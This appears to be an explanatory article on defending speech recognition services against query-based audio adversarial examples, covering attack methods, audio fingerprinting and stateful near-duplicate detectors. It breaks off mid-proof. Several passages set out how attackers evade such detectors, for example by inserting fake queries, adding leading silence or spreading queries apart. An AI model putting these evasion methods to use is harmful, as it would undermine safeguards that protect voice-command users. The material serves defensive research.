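# Detecting audio adversarial examples from repeated queries and spectral fingerprints

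## How attackers search for a recording that fools a speech system

Automatic speech recognition software turns recorded speech into text, which voice assistants use to take commands and conferencing services use to produce transcripts. An audio adversarial example is a recording altered slightly so that the software gets the words wrong while a person notices little or nothing. An attacker who cannot inspect the software can find one by trial and error, submitting one altered copy after another. These copies closely resemble one another, which should rarely happen in ordinary use. A service can therefore keep a compact record of recent submissions and raise an alarm when too many of them match.

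### From sound to text

To a computer, a recording is a long list of numbers, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. DeepSpeech, the recogniser attacked in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018), takes in 16,000 of these numbers for every second of sound. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, describes the usual stages that follow. The software picks out the stretches that contain speech and removes high frequencies. It cuts the rest into short overlapping frames, usually 20 milliseconds long, and measures the strength of each frequency in each frame. A neural network uses these measurements to calculate a probability for every character in the alphabet at each frame. One spoken sound lasts several frames, so "lock" may come out as "llo-ockk". The final stage, the decoder, turns that string into a readable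 word.

Services differ in how much of this they return. Google Cloud returns a transcript, sometimes with alternative transcripts, and a confidence value between 0 and 1, though it warns developers that the value may be inaccurate or missing. The response format in OpenAI's *Transcriptions* documentation contains the text and, optionally, log probabilities for the pieces of text. This extra information helps an attacker because a rise in confidence from 0.62 to 0.64 shows that a change helped, while the transcript alone may stay the same through many changes. A query is one submitted recording and the response to it.

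### A song that comes back as a command

In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) altered ordinary songs so that they still sounded like music to people, but Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser, transcribed them as voice commands such as "open the door". The team made more than 200 of these songs. Kaldi returned the intended command every time it received the sound file directly, and 96% of the time when a loudspeaker played the song. None of the more than 200 people in a listening study identified the commands.

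The original song is the carrier. Songs work well because people play them everywhere and a command is hard to notice under music. However, changes that make the command easier to recognise also make the song sound less like itself. Yuan and colleagues gave priority to preserving the song and accepted a slightly lower success rate. They pointed out that an attacker can compensate by repeating the same two-second command several times within one song.

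Let x be the carrier, δ the disturbance that the attacker adds, and f(x) the transcript of x. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a phrase t and looks for a δ such that f(x + δ) = t, while keeping the size of δ below some limit ε. In an untargeted attack, any wrong transcript counts as success. This is easier but often of little use because, as Carlini and Wagner remark, a misspelt word in a transcript hardly helps an adversary. Untargeted attacks become a real threat when the attacker wants to make whole transcripts useless.

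### Measuring the disturbance and the damage

Engineers express the size of δ in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale for ratios. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the carrier with the disturbance:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(carrier power / disturbance power) = 20 · log₁₀(carrier amplitude / disturbance amplitude)

Amplitude here is the height of the sound wave. A higher SNR means the disturbance is fainter relative to the song. If the disturbance's amplitude is a tenth of the song's, the SNR is 20 · log₁₀(10) = 20 dB, and the disturbance has a hundredth of the song's power.

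Some researchers invert the ratio, which reverses the sign. Carlini and Wagner compared the peak of the disturbance with the peak of the recording and got an average of −31 dB for speech, meaning the disturbance's peak was about one thirty-fifth of the speech's. They liken this to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. When they started with five-second clips of classical music instead, the search took more computation and the average rose to −20 dB. They acknowledge that decibels are an imperfect measure of what a listener will notice.

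Word error rate (WER) measures how wrong a transcript is. It adds up the substituted words (S), the missing words (D) and the extra words (I), and divides by the number of words in the correct text (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

If a person says "open the door" and the transcript reads "open a door now", there is one substitution and one extra word against three spoken words, so the WER is 2/3, or 67%. Enough extra words can push the WER above 100%. Evaluators usually remove punctuation, capitals and fillers such as "um" before counting errors. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 86 systems, and the best had an average WER of 5.42% on short English recordings as of late March 2026. Even a very good recogniser therefore gets about one word in eighteen wrong without an attack. An untargeted attack succeeds when the WER against the true words is high, while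 a targeted attack succeeds when the WER against the attacker's phrase is zero.

### What the attacker has to work with

In the white-box case the attacker holds the model itself, including all its internal parameters. The attacker can then calculate the gradient: for every number in the recording, whether raising or lowering it brings the output closer to the chosen phrase, and how strongly. Carlini and Wagner did this with DeepSpeech. They looked for the δ that minimised

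|δ|² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t)

where ℓ measures how far the model's output is from the phrase t, and the constant c sets how much that counts against the size of the disturbance. They also put a ceiling on the loudness of δ. Each time they found a solution they lowered the ceiling and carried on, until they could find no more. They tried 100 recordings with ten wrong phrases each and succeeded every time, at a cost of about an hour on one graphics card per recording. An attacker with a copy of the model can do all of this at home, and a company that runs the same model as a service would see none of it.

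In the black-box case, the attacker can only submit recordings and read the answers, like any customer of a commercial speech service, and so has to estimate the gradient from queries. Abdullah and colleagues also describe a still weaker "no-box" attacker, who knows nothing about the system. Their example is a caller who knows that a surveillance system is transcribing the phone line but has no access to it.

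In a transfer attack, the attacker doesn't have the target model, so they build the recording on a model they do have and then play it to the target. Researchers have disputed for years whether this works on speech. Abdullah and colleagues found in 2020 that recordings built with gradients almost never transferred, even between two copies of one system trained separately on the same data with the same settings. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, then built each disturbance on several models of different designs together. They got four online speech services to recognize their chosen commands with a 100% success rate, at an average SNR of 21.91 dB, without querying the services while building the recordings.

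More recent work exploits the common practice of training a public model further on private data. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) built disturbances using only the public model and played them to the private versions. Across three languages and four models, the average WER rose from 16.4% to 92.6%, with the SNR never below 27 dB. These attacks were untargeted, so they produced garbled text rather than a chosen command. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) still lists poor transfer to black-box recognisers as a common limitation of existing attacks, but presents one that transfers better. Success probably depends on how closely the attacker's models are related to the target, or on how varied those models are.

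Only a black-box search requires sending the target a run of similar recordings, so a detector that looks for repetition can miss other attacks. A transfer attack, for example, can succeed with the first adversarial recording the attacker sends. The attacker may have queried the target beforehand to train a stand-in model, but those queries can be ordinary, varied speech.

### The search, step by step

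Attacks of this kind differ a great deal in detail and very little in outline. Abdullah and colleagues reduce all iterative attacks to one loop, which for a song and the phrase "open the door" goes roughly like this:

1. Submit the current recording. At the start this may be the song itself, or the song with a quiet copy of the spoken command mixed in.
2. Read the answer. If the transcript is "open the door" and the disturbance is faint enough, stop.
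3. Otherwise make some slightly altered copies, submit those too, and note which ones bring the answer closer to the phrase.
4. Change the current recording a little in the direction that helped, and go back to the first step.

Most of the queries go into the third step. Suppose the service returns enough information for the attacker to compute a score L(x), which falls as the answer gets closer to the phrase. To find out whether a small pattern of changes u helps, the attacker submits the recording with and without it and calculates

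[L(x + h·u) − L(x)] / h

where h is the strength of the change. The result approximates the true slope only if h is small, which means that the two recordings have to be almost the same. One such comparison is not much to go on. A four-second clip at 16,000 numbers per second contains 64,000 numbers, and testing them one at a time would take 64,000 queries for a single step. Attackers therefore change many numbers at once in random patterns and combine the answers. If the service returns only text, small changes will often leave the answer exactly as it was, and the attacker needs a whole cluster of nearby recordings to find where the transcript flips. How many queries a complete search takes varies enormously between attacks, from hundreds to hundreds of thousands.

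The limit on the disturbance also keeps the queries close to one another. If every query stays within ε of the carrier x, then two queries x + δ₁ and x + δ₂ differ by δ₁ − δ₂, which cannot be larger than 2ε. However, an attacker can start outside the limit. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, a study of image recognition, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) describe an attack that starts from a different picture that already has the label the attacker wants. It moves towards the original picture in small steps, keeping that label throughout. Its early queries are far from the original, but each is close to the one before because the steps are small and estimating the next step requires nearby samples.

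Successive queries resemble each other more reliably than they resemble the carrier. Queries that differ only slightly are called near-duplicate queries, and an attacker who spreads them further apart gets worse estimates.

### Judging one recording or judging a sequence

Many detectors examine each recording by itself. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) transforms the incoming audio, for instance by compressing it, and transcribes both the original and the transformed version. Mild distortion tends to change the transcript of an adversarial example much more than that of an ordinary recording. The detector flags the recording if the difference between the two transcripts, measured in characters, exceeds a set threshold.

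Methods closely related to this one exist for speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to the claimed speaker. *MDD* (2025) and *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) both describe detectors that clean the recording and compare the speaker scores before and after.

A detector that examines a single recording needs no query history and may catch a transferred recording the first time it appears. But the attacker completely controls the recording, which is the detector's only evidence. Hussain and colleagues describe an earlier detector that transcribed the opening part of a recording and compared the result with the opening of the full transcript. Other researchers built that check into their search and fooled the detector every time. Some of the transformations in *WaveGuard* held up better against an attacker who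 knew the defence.

Stateful detection, which Chen and colleagues proposed for image classifiers, looks for attacks across a series of queries without deciding whether any single input is adversarial. The service stores each account's recent queries and compares every new query with them. If the new query is too close to several stored ones, the service treats the series as an attack in progress and can close the account. It can therefore detect an attack before the attacker has a working adversarial example. Fang and colleagues cite the ease of detecting many similar queries as a reason for wanting an attack on speech systems that sends no queries. Chen and colleagues say their method cannot, by definition, catch such an attack, and they suggest running it alongside a defence against transfer attacks.

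A detector of this kind needs three parts: a measure of similarity, a query memory and an alarm threshold.

The similarity measure should rate two recordings as alike when they sound alike. Comparing raw audio samples does this poorly. Chen and colleagues found that slightly rotating or shifting an image changed the pixel-by-pixel distance enough for an attacker to evade detection, and a delay of a few milliseconds can similarly distort a comparison of sound waves. Comparing raw samples also requires the service to store full copies of customers' recordings. An audio fingerprint, a compact summary that usually records the strongest frequencies over time, is meant to solve both problems.

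The query memory is a record of recent queries or their fingerprints. Its designer has to decide how many queries to keep, how long to keep them, and whether to keep a separate record for each account.

The alarm threshold is the degree of similarity at which the detector raises an alarm. A looser threshold catches more attacks and also raises the false-positive rate, the share of harmless queries that the detector flags. Choosing the threshold requires no examples of attacks. For its single-recording detector, *MDD* gives a rule that works for any suspicion score d: run a set T of harmless recordings through the detector and take

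τ = the smallest value for which (number of recordings in T with d > τ) / (number of recordings in T) ≤ target false-positive rate

Chen and colleagues set their threshold similarly, so that 0.1% of their training images would trigger an alarm if they arrived in random order. They note that some earlier researchers working on adversarial example detection had accepted a false alarm rate of about 5%, and that a real service might need a rate below 0.1%. At a million harmless queries a day, 0.1% is a thousand false alarms, and that figure holds only if the recordings in T resemble what customers send, including the order of the queries.

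## How a recording becomes a fingerprint and is compared with earlier queries

Audio fingerprints come from music identification, where software has to identify a song from a few seconds recorded on a phone, for example in a bar. It has to find the song in a database despite the chatter, the small microphone and the compression on the phone line. A service looking for near-duplicate queries has much the same problem, because it has to recognise one recording under many slightly different disturbances. The differences are that the attacker chose the disturbances and the database holds recent queries instead of songs.

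### From a sound wave to a spectrogram

Most fingerprints start from the frequencies present at each moment. The Fourier transform measures how much of each frequency a stretch of sound contains, but it averages over the whole stretch. AudioLabs' *Discrete Short-Time Fourier Transform (STFT)*, a teaching notebook from a German audio research institute, points out that this hides when each frequency occurred. Aalto University's *Spectrogram and the STFT* explains that transforming a whole spoken sentence gives an average of all its speech sounds. The transform of "open the door" would look much like that of the same three words in any other order.

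The short-time Fourier transform (STFT) gets round this by transforming each short window of sound separately, like the frames in a speech recogniser:

X(t, f) = Σ x[t + n] · w[n] · e^(−2πi·f·n/N), summed over n = 0, 1, …, N − 1

In this formula, t is the point where the window starts, f is the index of the frequency, and N is the number of samples in the window. The factor w[n] usually fades the sound in and out at the window's edges, because an abrupt cut would add frequencies that the recording doesn't contain. The magnitude |X(t, f)| is the strength of frequency f around time t. A spectrogram shows the magnitudes for successive windows as columns side by side, with time running from left to right and frequency from bottom to top.

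A longer window separates closer frequencies but places a sound less precisely in time. At 16,000 samples per second, a window of 1,024 samples lasts 64 milliseconds and measures frequencies 15.6 Hz apart, while a window of 256 samples lasts 16 milliseconds and measures frequencies 62.5 Hz apart.

A spectrogram is still too detailed to serve as a fingerprint, because every small disturbance slightly changes almost all of its values. The two classic methods each keep a different part of the spectrogram that survives such changes.

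### Pairs of peaks

The method behind the music recognition service Shazam keeps only the peaks. Wang, in *An Industrial-Strength Audio Search Algorithm* (2003), described how it works. A point in the spectrogram counts as a peak if it is stronger than all its neighbours. AudioLabs' *Audio Identification* writes the condition for a peak at (t₀, f₀) as

|X(t₀, f₀)| ≥ |X(t, f)| for every point with |t − t₀| ≤ a and |f − f₀| ≤ b

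where a and b set the size of the neighbourhood. A larger neighbourhood leaves fewer peaks and spreads them more evenly. The method then discards the strength of each peak and keeps only its position. What remains looks like a map of stars, and Wang called it a constellation map. Turning up the bass changes the strength of many peaks but moves few of them, so the map stays nearly the same. Noise adds some false peaks and hides some real ones, and the rest of the pattern still matches.

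A single peak is not very distinctive. With 1,024 possible frequencies, its frequency carries only 10 bits of information, and a great many songs will have a peak there. Wang therefore combined peaks into pairs. The program takes one peak as an anchor and pairs it with several others in a region close to it. Each pair gives three numbers:

(f₁, f₂, t₂ − t₁)

The program describes each pair of spectral peaks with three numbers, which are the two frequencies and the time between the peaks. It packs these into a single integer, called a hash, that it can look up quickly. If each number takes 10 bits, the hash has 30 bits, which makes an accidental match about a million times less likely than with one frequency. Since the hash includes the time between the peaks but not when they occur in the recording, it is the same wherever the excerpt starts.

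Pairing has a cost, because both peaks have to survive the noise. If each survives with probability p, a given pair survives with probability p². Wang compensated by pairing each anchor with F other peaks, so the probability that an anchor yields at least one surviving pair is

p · [1 − (1 − p)^F]

With F = 10 and p = 0.5, this is 0.4995, almost the same as for a single peak. At p = 0.1 it falls to 0.065, so heavy noise does more harm.

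To compare an excerpt with a song, the program finds the hashes they have in common and subtracts each hash's time in the excerpt from its time in the song. If the excerpt comes from one minute into the song, many of these differences will be close to 60 seconds, while those from chance matches will be scattered. The score is the number of matches in the largest cluster of differences. Wang reported that in a badly corrupted 15-second excerpt, 1–2% of the hashes can be enough to identify the song.

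Wang tested 250 excerpts against 10,000 popular songs, adding noise recorded in a busy pub. The program recognised half of the 15-second excerpts at an SNR of about −9 dB, half of the 10-second ones at −6 dB and half of the 5-second ones at −3 dB. At −3 dB the noise has twice the power of the music. Adding mobile phone compression raised these levels to −3, 0 and +4 dB. Attackers who want to go unnoticed by listeners use far fainter disturbances, often at an SNR of around 20 dB, so loudness alone is unlikely to hide their queries from this kind of fingerprint. However, an attacker can aim the disturbance at the peaks, which the pub noise did not do.

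Changes in speed and pitch are much harder for this method to handle. AudioLabs made one version of a Beatles song about 10% faster and another with a higher pitch. Matching the constellation maps failed for both, because a faster tempo moves the peaks closer together in time and a higher pitch moves every peak up in frequency.

### Signs of energy differences

A year before Wang's paper, two researchers at Philips published a fingerprint that uses the whole spectrogram between 300 and 2,000 Hz. Haitsma and Kalker, in *A Highly Robust Audio Fingerprinting System* (2002), divided this range into 33 frequency bands. Every 11.6 milliseconds their program measures the energy E(n, m) in each band m of the current frame n. It then compares neighbouring bands, and checks whether the difference between them has grown since the previous frame:

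F(n, m) = 1 if [E(n, m) − E(n, m + 1)] − [E(n − 1, m) − E(n − 1, m + 1)] > 0, and 0 otherwise

Suppose two neighbouring bands have energies of 9 and 5 in the current frame and had 7 and 4 in the previous one. The difference has grown from 3 to 4, so the bit is 1. Doubling all four energies leaves the bit unchanged, so the recording's volume doesn't matter. The 33 bands give 32 bits per frame, and 256 successive frames, about three seconds of sound, give a block of 8,192 bits.

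The program compares two blocks by counting the bits that differ and dividing by 8,192. Haitsma and Kalker called this the bit error rate and declared a match below 0.35. Unrelated songs should differ in about half of their bits, and in 100,000 randomly chosen pairs of blocks the rate was close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.0148. The threshold is therefore about ten standard deviations below the average, and they calculated a false match rate of 3.6 · 10⁻²⁰ per comparison. They assumed that the rates follow a normal distribution even that far from the average, and they used a library of 10,000 songs. One customer's recordings, made with one voice on one microphone, may well resemble each other more than those songs do.

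They also altered excerpts from four songs and measured the error rates:

| Change to the recording | Bit error rate across the four songs |
|---|---|
| Faint white noise | 0.009–0.036 |
| MP3 compression at 128 kbit/s | 0.078–0.085 |
| MP3 compression at 32 kbit/s | 0.096–0.174 |
| Mobile phone compression | 0.144–0.181 |
| The same with poor reception | 0.247–0.324 |
| Tempo changed by 4%, pitch kept | 0.174–0.207 |
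| Tempo and pitch both changed by 1% | 0.102–0.260 |
| Tempo and pitch both changed by 4% | 0.355–0.472 |

Only the last change took the rate above 0.35. Haitsma and Kalker put the practical limit at about 2.5% in either direction. Small time shifts cause little trouble because each frame is 0.37 seconds long and overlaps almost entirely with the next. For larger shifts, the program has to compare the block with different positions in the stored recording.

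A disturbance above 2,000 Hz barely changes this fingerprint. This helps detect near-duplicates, because an attacker who alters the high frequencies keeps submitting recordings whose fingerprints match. But much of the difference between an "s" and an "f" is also above 2,000 Hz, so the fingerprint loses some of what distinguishes one utterance from another.

### Fingerprints learned from examples

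Wang, Haitsma and Kalker each chose in advance which features of a sound to use. More recent systems train a neural network to find them. *Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models* (2025) describes the usual procedure, called contrastive learning. The network receives a recording and an altered copy, for example one with added noise or a different pitch, and turns each into a list of numbers. Training brings the two lists closer together and usually also moves the lists for different recordings apart. The resulting fingerprint therefore changes little under the kinds of alteration used in training, but may change more under others. *PeakNetFP* (2025) combines the old and new approaches by training a network on spectral peaks, with the aim of withstanding extreme time stretching.

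The designers can also choose changes that should alter the fingerprint. *SpeechVerifier* (2025), a system for showing that nobody has tampered with a published speech, is trained to treat a compressed copy as the same recording and a copy with a word removed as a different one. It needs this training because such an edit barely affects coarser comparisons. Deleting "not" from "do not" in a 20-second speech changes about 0.2 seconds of sound and leaves the similarity above 99%. Coarser comparisons are better for detecting attacks, because two queries should match whenever they share nearly all their sound, even if the attacker has just altered the part that carries the command.

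Most fingerprint research uses music, which leaves open how well the methods work on voices. Altwlkany, Selmanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Applicability and Generalization of Audio Fingerprinting Methods to Speech*, compared three of them on nearly 45,000 recordings by 110 English speakers. One was audfprint, an open-source program that grew out of Ellis's implementation of the ideas behind Shazam. The other two, GraFPrint and PTC, use neural networks. For each of 25 experiments the team altered 1,100 of the recordings and measured the hit rate, the percentage of individual fingerprints that led back to the correct original:

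| Change to the speech recording | audfprint | GraFPrint | PTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background noise, SNR 20 dB | 72.9% | 88.4% | 82.9% |
| Background noise, SNR 5 dB | 33.6% | 59.9% | 35.9% |
| Echo of a room | 27.8% | 77.2% | 47.6% |
| Different starting point | 91.0% | 80.9% | 96.7% |
| Pitch raised by half a semitone | 0.1% | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| Pitch raised by one semitone | 0.0% | 98.0% | 42.0% |

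A shift of half a semitone changes frequencies by about 3% and makes peak-pair matching fail completely. Haitsma and Kalker found that their own method tolerates speed changes only up to about that size. PTC also kept a hit rate near 100% on recordings made 15% faster or slower. All three methods worked well on MP3-compressed recordings.

All three systems did worse on speech than on music. At an SNR of 5 dB, audfprint's hit rate was 63.4% on music and 33.6% on speech. The gap looks even larger for the neural networks, GraFPrint and PTC, which had hit rates of 98.3% and 93.9% on music. However, Altwlkany and colleagues took those two figures from the papers that introduced the systems, so the conditions may differ. A system can still identify a recording at a low hit rate, because one recording produces many fingerprints and a fraction of them can be enough. But a low hit rate leaves less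 margin for a short spoken command than for a song.

When PTC matched pitch-shifted recordings to the wrong originals, 29.7% of the wrong matches had the same speaker and none had the same text. Choosing at random among 110 speakers would pick the same speaker about 1% of the time. The effect was much weaker in GraFPrint. In its worst experiment, with recordings sped up by 15%, 6.4% of the wrong matches had the same speaker and 4.2% had the same text. This matters for a detector because a fingerprint that partly encodes the voice will make harmless queries from one person, such as someone who dictates messages all day, look somewhat alike.

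### From a fingerprint to an alarm

Guo, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Universal Defense for Query-Based Audio Adversarial Attacks*, built a stateful detector for speech recognition around spectral peaks. It uses no neural network. They argue that this makes it harder to attack, because an attacker can't optimise against it with gradients in the usual way. When a new query arrives, the detector does the following:

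1. It filters the recording and cuts it into frames.
2. It applies the STFT to each frame.
3. It runs a maximum filter over the resulting spectrogram. The filter replaces each value with the largest value in its neighbourhood, so the peaks are the points where the value stays the same.
4. It records each peak as a pair {f, t}, the frequency and the time at which it occurs, and turns these pairs into a vector x of fixed length. This vector is the fingerprint.
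5. It compares x with the fingerprints y₁, …, yₖ of the last k queries, where k = 75.
6. It combines the k similarity scores into a weighted mean s.
7. It raises an alarm if s is above a threshold τ.

The similarity in the fifth step is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

sᵢ = (x · yᵢ) / (|x| · |yᵢ|)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator divides by their lengths. Two vectors pointing in the same direction score 1, and two with nothing in common score 0. The sixth step is then

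s = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + αₖsₖ, with α₁ + α₂ + … + αₖ = 1

Guo and colleagues cite Wang for the fingerprint, but their pairs are different. Wang's hash joins two peaks and keeps the time between them, while theirs joins a single peak's frequency to its own time. They don't specify how the pairs become a vector, and this affects the scores a great deal. If the vector simply listed frequencies and times as positive numbers, even unrelated recordings would score highly: two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75. Their thresholds are far below that. The vector therefore probably works more like a grid, with a 1 in each cell that contains a peak and a 0 everywhere else. The cosine of two such grids is easy to calculate:

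sᵢ = (number of shared peaks) / √(peaks in x · peaks in yᵢ)

Two recordings with 100 peaks each would score 0.9 if they shared 90 of them and 0.1 if they shared 10.

On this reading, the detector should tolerate faint noise about as well as other peak methods do, since most of the peaks stay where they are. But it may not tolerate time shifts. If an attacker adds a tenth of a second of silence at the beginning, every peak moves to a different cell, and the score could drop to the level of an unrelated recording. Wang avoided this by using time differences, and AudioLabs slides one map along the other until they line up, but Guo and colleagues' formula does neither. The detector could adopt either method without much extra computation, because it makes only 75 comparisons per query and doesn't need the speed that a database of a million songs requires.

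### Choosing the memory length and the threshold

Guo and colleagues define k as the shortest run of queries from which the detector can conclude that someone is building an adversarial example. Storing more queries gives the detector more evidence but takes more computing. To find a suitable k, they used two collections of harmless recordings, one of 10,553 short music clips and one of speech. For each k, they set the threshold by Chen and colleagues' rule, which allows false alarms on 0.1% of the recordings. The threshold fell steeply at first and levelled off at around k = 75, as expected of an average, because a single chance resemblance raises the mean a lot with three stored queries but hardly changes it with 75.

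At k = 75, the thresholds for the two collections were 0.313711 and 0.207398. The method isn't precise to six decimals, because 0.1% of 10,553 clips is only about ten clips, and a different ten would have produced a slightly different threshold. With two thresholds, the service must either decide which one applies to each query or use the lower one for everything and accept more false alarms.

The service also has to keep a separate memory for each account, or for some other small group of queries. A service with a million queries a day receives about twelve per second. If all customers shared one memory of 75 entries, new queries would replace every entry in six or seven seconds, and an attacker who waited ten seconds between queries would never have one compared with their earlier ones.

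While a new account's memory holds fewer than 75 queries, the detector compares each new query with whatever is there. Taken literally, this means a customer who uploads a file, loses the connection and uploads it again gets a score of 1 on the second query. Given how Guo and colleagues define k, it would make sense to wait until the memory is full before raising any alarm, although this would give each new account 75 unchecked queries.

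### Weights for odd entries

An attacker can try to lower the mean by mixing unrelated recordings, which Guo and colleagues call fake queries, into the sequence. The weights αᵢ are their response. For each stored query i, the detector takes a small group of stored queries around it and calculates the mean and standard deviation of their scores. The weight is

αᵢ = 1 − (standard deviationᵢ / meanᵢ)

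after which the detector divides every weight by the sum of all of them, so that they add up to 1. The group starts with two queries and grows to seven, a tenth of the memory length rounded down. It then shrinks to half its size and grows again, and so on through the memory.

Some invented scores show what this does. Assume that each group has five scores, and that near-duplicates score 0.9 and unrelated recordings 0.1:

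| Scores in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Weight before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.32 | −0.23 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |

A single fake query in a run of near-duplicates gets a lower weight, as intended, but so do the real attack queries on either side of it, because their groups also contain the fake. If the attacker inserts a fake after every four real attack queries, every group of five contains exactly one fake, so all the weights are equal and the formula has no effect. A block of fakes gets full weight because its scores don't vary. A single near-duplicate among unrelated recordings gets a negative weight, so its high score lowers the total, unless the program sets negative weights to zero.

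The formula discounts places where the scores change, but it should discount low scores. A simpler remedy is to score each query using only the closest few entries in memory, as Chen, Carlini and Wagner's image detector does. Fake queries then can't dilute the score, although enough of them can still push the real ones out of memory.

### What the similarity score has to satisfy

Guo and colleagues list four requirements for a similarity score s(x, y) between fingerprints:

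- s(x, y) ≥ 0
- s(x, y) = 1 only if x = y
- s(x, y) = s(y, x)
- s(x, y) + s(x, z) ≥ s(y, z)

Cosine similarity meets the first condition if the vectors have no negative entries, and it always meets the third. It can break the second because a vector and its double point in the same direction and score 1, but this can't happen when the fingerprints are grids of zeros and ones.

The fourth requirement fails. If x = (1, 0) and y and z are both (0, 1), then s(x, y) and s(x, z) are both 0 because x is at right angles to y and z, while s(y, z) is 1. The requirement would then mean 0 + 0 ≥ 1. This happens in a detector whenever someone sends the same file twice and then submits a new song.

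Guo and colleagues apply the triangle inequality to a similarity score, which is large when recordings are alike. The inequality holds for distances, which are small when things are alike, and no sensible similarity score could satisfy it. If z is the same as y, and identical fingerprints score 1, the inequality becomes 2 · s(x, y) ≥ 1, so any two recordings would have to score at least 0.5. Every query would then be above both of the paper's thresholds.

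The detector still works, because its steps never use the triangle inequality. The angle between two vectors does obey that inequality, which limits how far apart two attack queries can be. If each query has a cosine of 0.9 with the carrier, each is about 26 degrees from it. The two queries are then at most about 52 degrees apart, so their cosine with each other is at least 0.62, however the attacker chose the two disturbances.

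The guarantee weakens over a long chain of small steps. Haitsma and Kalker similarly observed that, to a listener, X may sound like Y and Y like Z without X sounding like Z. When an attacker starts from a different recording and approaches the carrier step by step, the first and last of 75 queries may have little in common. The mean similarity over the whole memory will then be lower than the similarity between neighbouring queries.

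### How many near-duplicates set off the alarm

A made-up example shows how the average behaves. Suppose that near-duplicates score 0.9 with the new query, unrelated recordings score 0.1, all the weights are equal and the threshold is 0.3137. If m of the 75 stored queries are near-duplicates, the mean is

s = [0.9 · m + 0.1 · (75 − m)] / 75 = 0.1 + 0.8 · m / 75

With m = 20 this is 0.3133, just below the threshold, and with m = 21 it is 0.324, just above it. The detector therefore needs 21 near-duplicates in its memory, 28% of the total, and raises the alarm when the next one arrives. At the lower threshold of 0.2074, 11 would be enough.

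For other values, let a be the score of a near-duplicate and b that of an unrelated recording. The alarm requires

m > k · (τ − b) / (a − b)

The result depends strongly on both scores. When Guo and colleagues inserted random noise into music clips, the similarities ranged from 0.36 to 1, so some altered copies scored far below 0.9. If an attacker could keep the similarity of every query at 0.36, with the other values unchanged, the detector would need 62 near-duplicates instead of 21.

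When unrelated recordings score higher, fewer near-duplicates are needed to exceed the threshold. At b = 0.2 and a = 0.9, 13 are enough. At b = 0.32, the account exceeds the threshold without any. A customer who submits successive episodes of the same podcast, with the same voice and opening tune, could conceivably reach that level. The detector would then be responding to a general resemblance among the customer's recordings, which no threshold on the mean can distinguish from a smaller number of very close copies.

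## What theory says about catching attacks without flagging ordinary users

A detector gives every pair of recordings a similarity score s. Pairs of harmless queries have one distribution of scores, and pairs from the same attack have another that lies mostly higher. An alarm threshold τ cuts through both distributions and gives two rates:

p = the probability that a harmless pair scores above τ

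r = the probability that an attack pair scores above τ

Here p is the false-match rate and r is the detection rate, each for a single comparison. A stricter threshold lowers both. This invented example assumes normally distributed scores, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05 for harmless pairs, and a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.15 for attack pairs. The last column shows the detection rate if the attacker spreads the queries further apart and the attack mean falls to 0.3.

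| Threshold | False-match rate p | Detection rate r | r with an attack mean of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.13% | 99.0% | 63% |
| 0.30 | 0.003% | 97.7% | 50% |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes the same trade-off in software that looks for intruders on computer systems. A plot of r against p always runs from 0% on both axes, where the detector flags nothing, to 100% on both, where it flags everything. Changing the threshold only moves the detector along this curve. A better curve requires a better fingerprint or another kind of evidence.

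An attacker can make the curve worse. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, point out that image detectors usually compute a quick approximation of the similarity measure their designers intended. An attacker can therefore look for pairs of inputs that are within ε of each other by the intended measure but at least δ apart by the approximation. An audio example would be adding a short silence to the start of a recording, which may defeat Guo and colleagues' fingerprint.

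### Upper limits on the detection rate

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived limits on r for a given p. They began with a toy model in which an input is a list of d numbers. The feature extractor, the part of a detector that computes the fingerprint, rounds each number to the nearest whole number. Each harmless input comes from its own normal distribution around a different point on the grid of whole numbers. This favours the detector because it keeps harmless inputs well apart. The attacker adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation β to each number, and the detector flags a query only if its rounded version is identical to an earlier one. The limit is then

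r ≤ 1 − [2 − 2Φ(0.5/β)]^d · (1 − p)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

This limit is valid but far looser than it needs to be. The bracket raised to the power d is the probability that the noise changes all d rounded numbers, when changing one is enough to escape detection. Using the probability that at least one of them changes gives

r ≤ 1 − [1 − (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)^d] · (1 − p)

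With d = 100, β = 0.2 and p = 0.1%, the published formula allows a detection rate of practically 100%, while the corrected one allows at most 29%. Each of the 100 numbers has only a 1.2% chance of changing, but there is a 71% chance that at least one will, so a detector that requires exact matches is very fragile.

Their general result covers any feature extractor H that satisfies

K_L · |x₁ − x₂| ≤ |H(x₁) − H(x₂)| ≤ K_U · |x₁ − x₂|

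for every pair of inputs. The constants K_L and K_U limit how much H can shrink or stretch a distance. The detector now flags a query if its fingerprint is within a distance t of an earlier one. The proof has three steps:

1. The detector can flag an attack query only if the length of the added noise, |δ|, is at most t/K_L.
2. It flags every harmless pair that is closer together than t/K_U.
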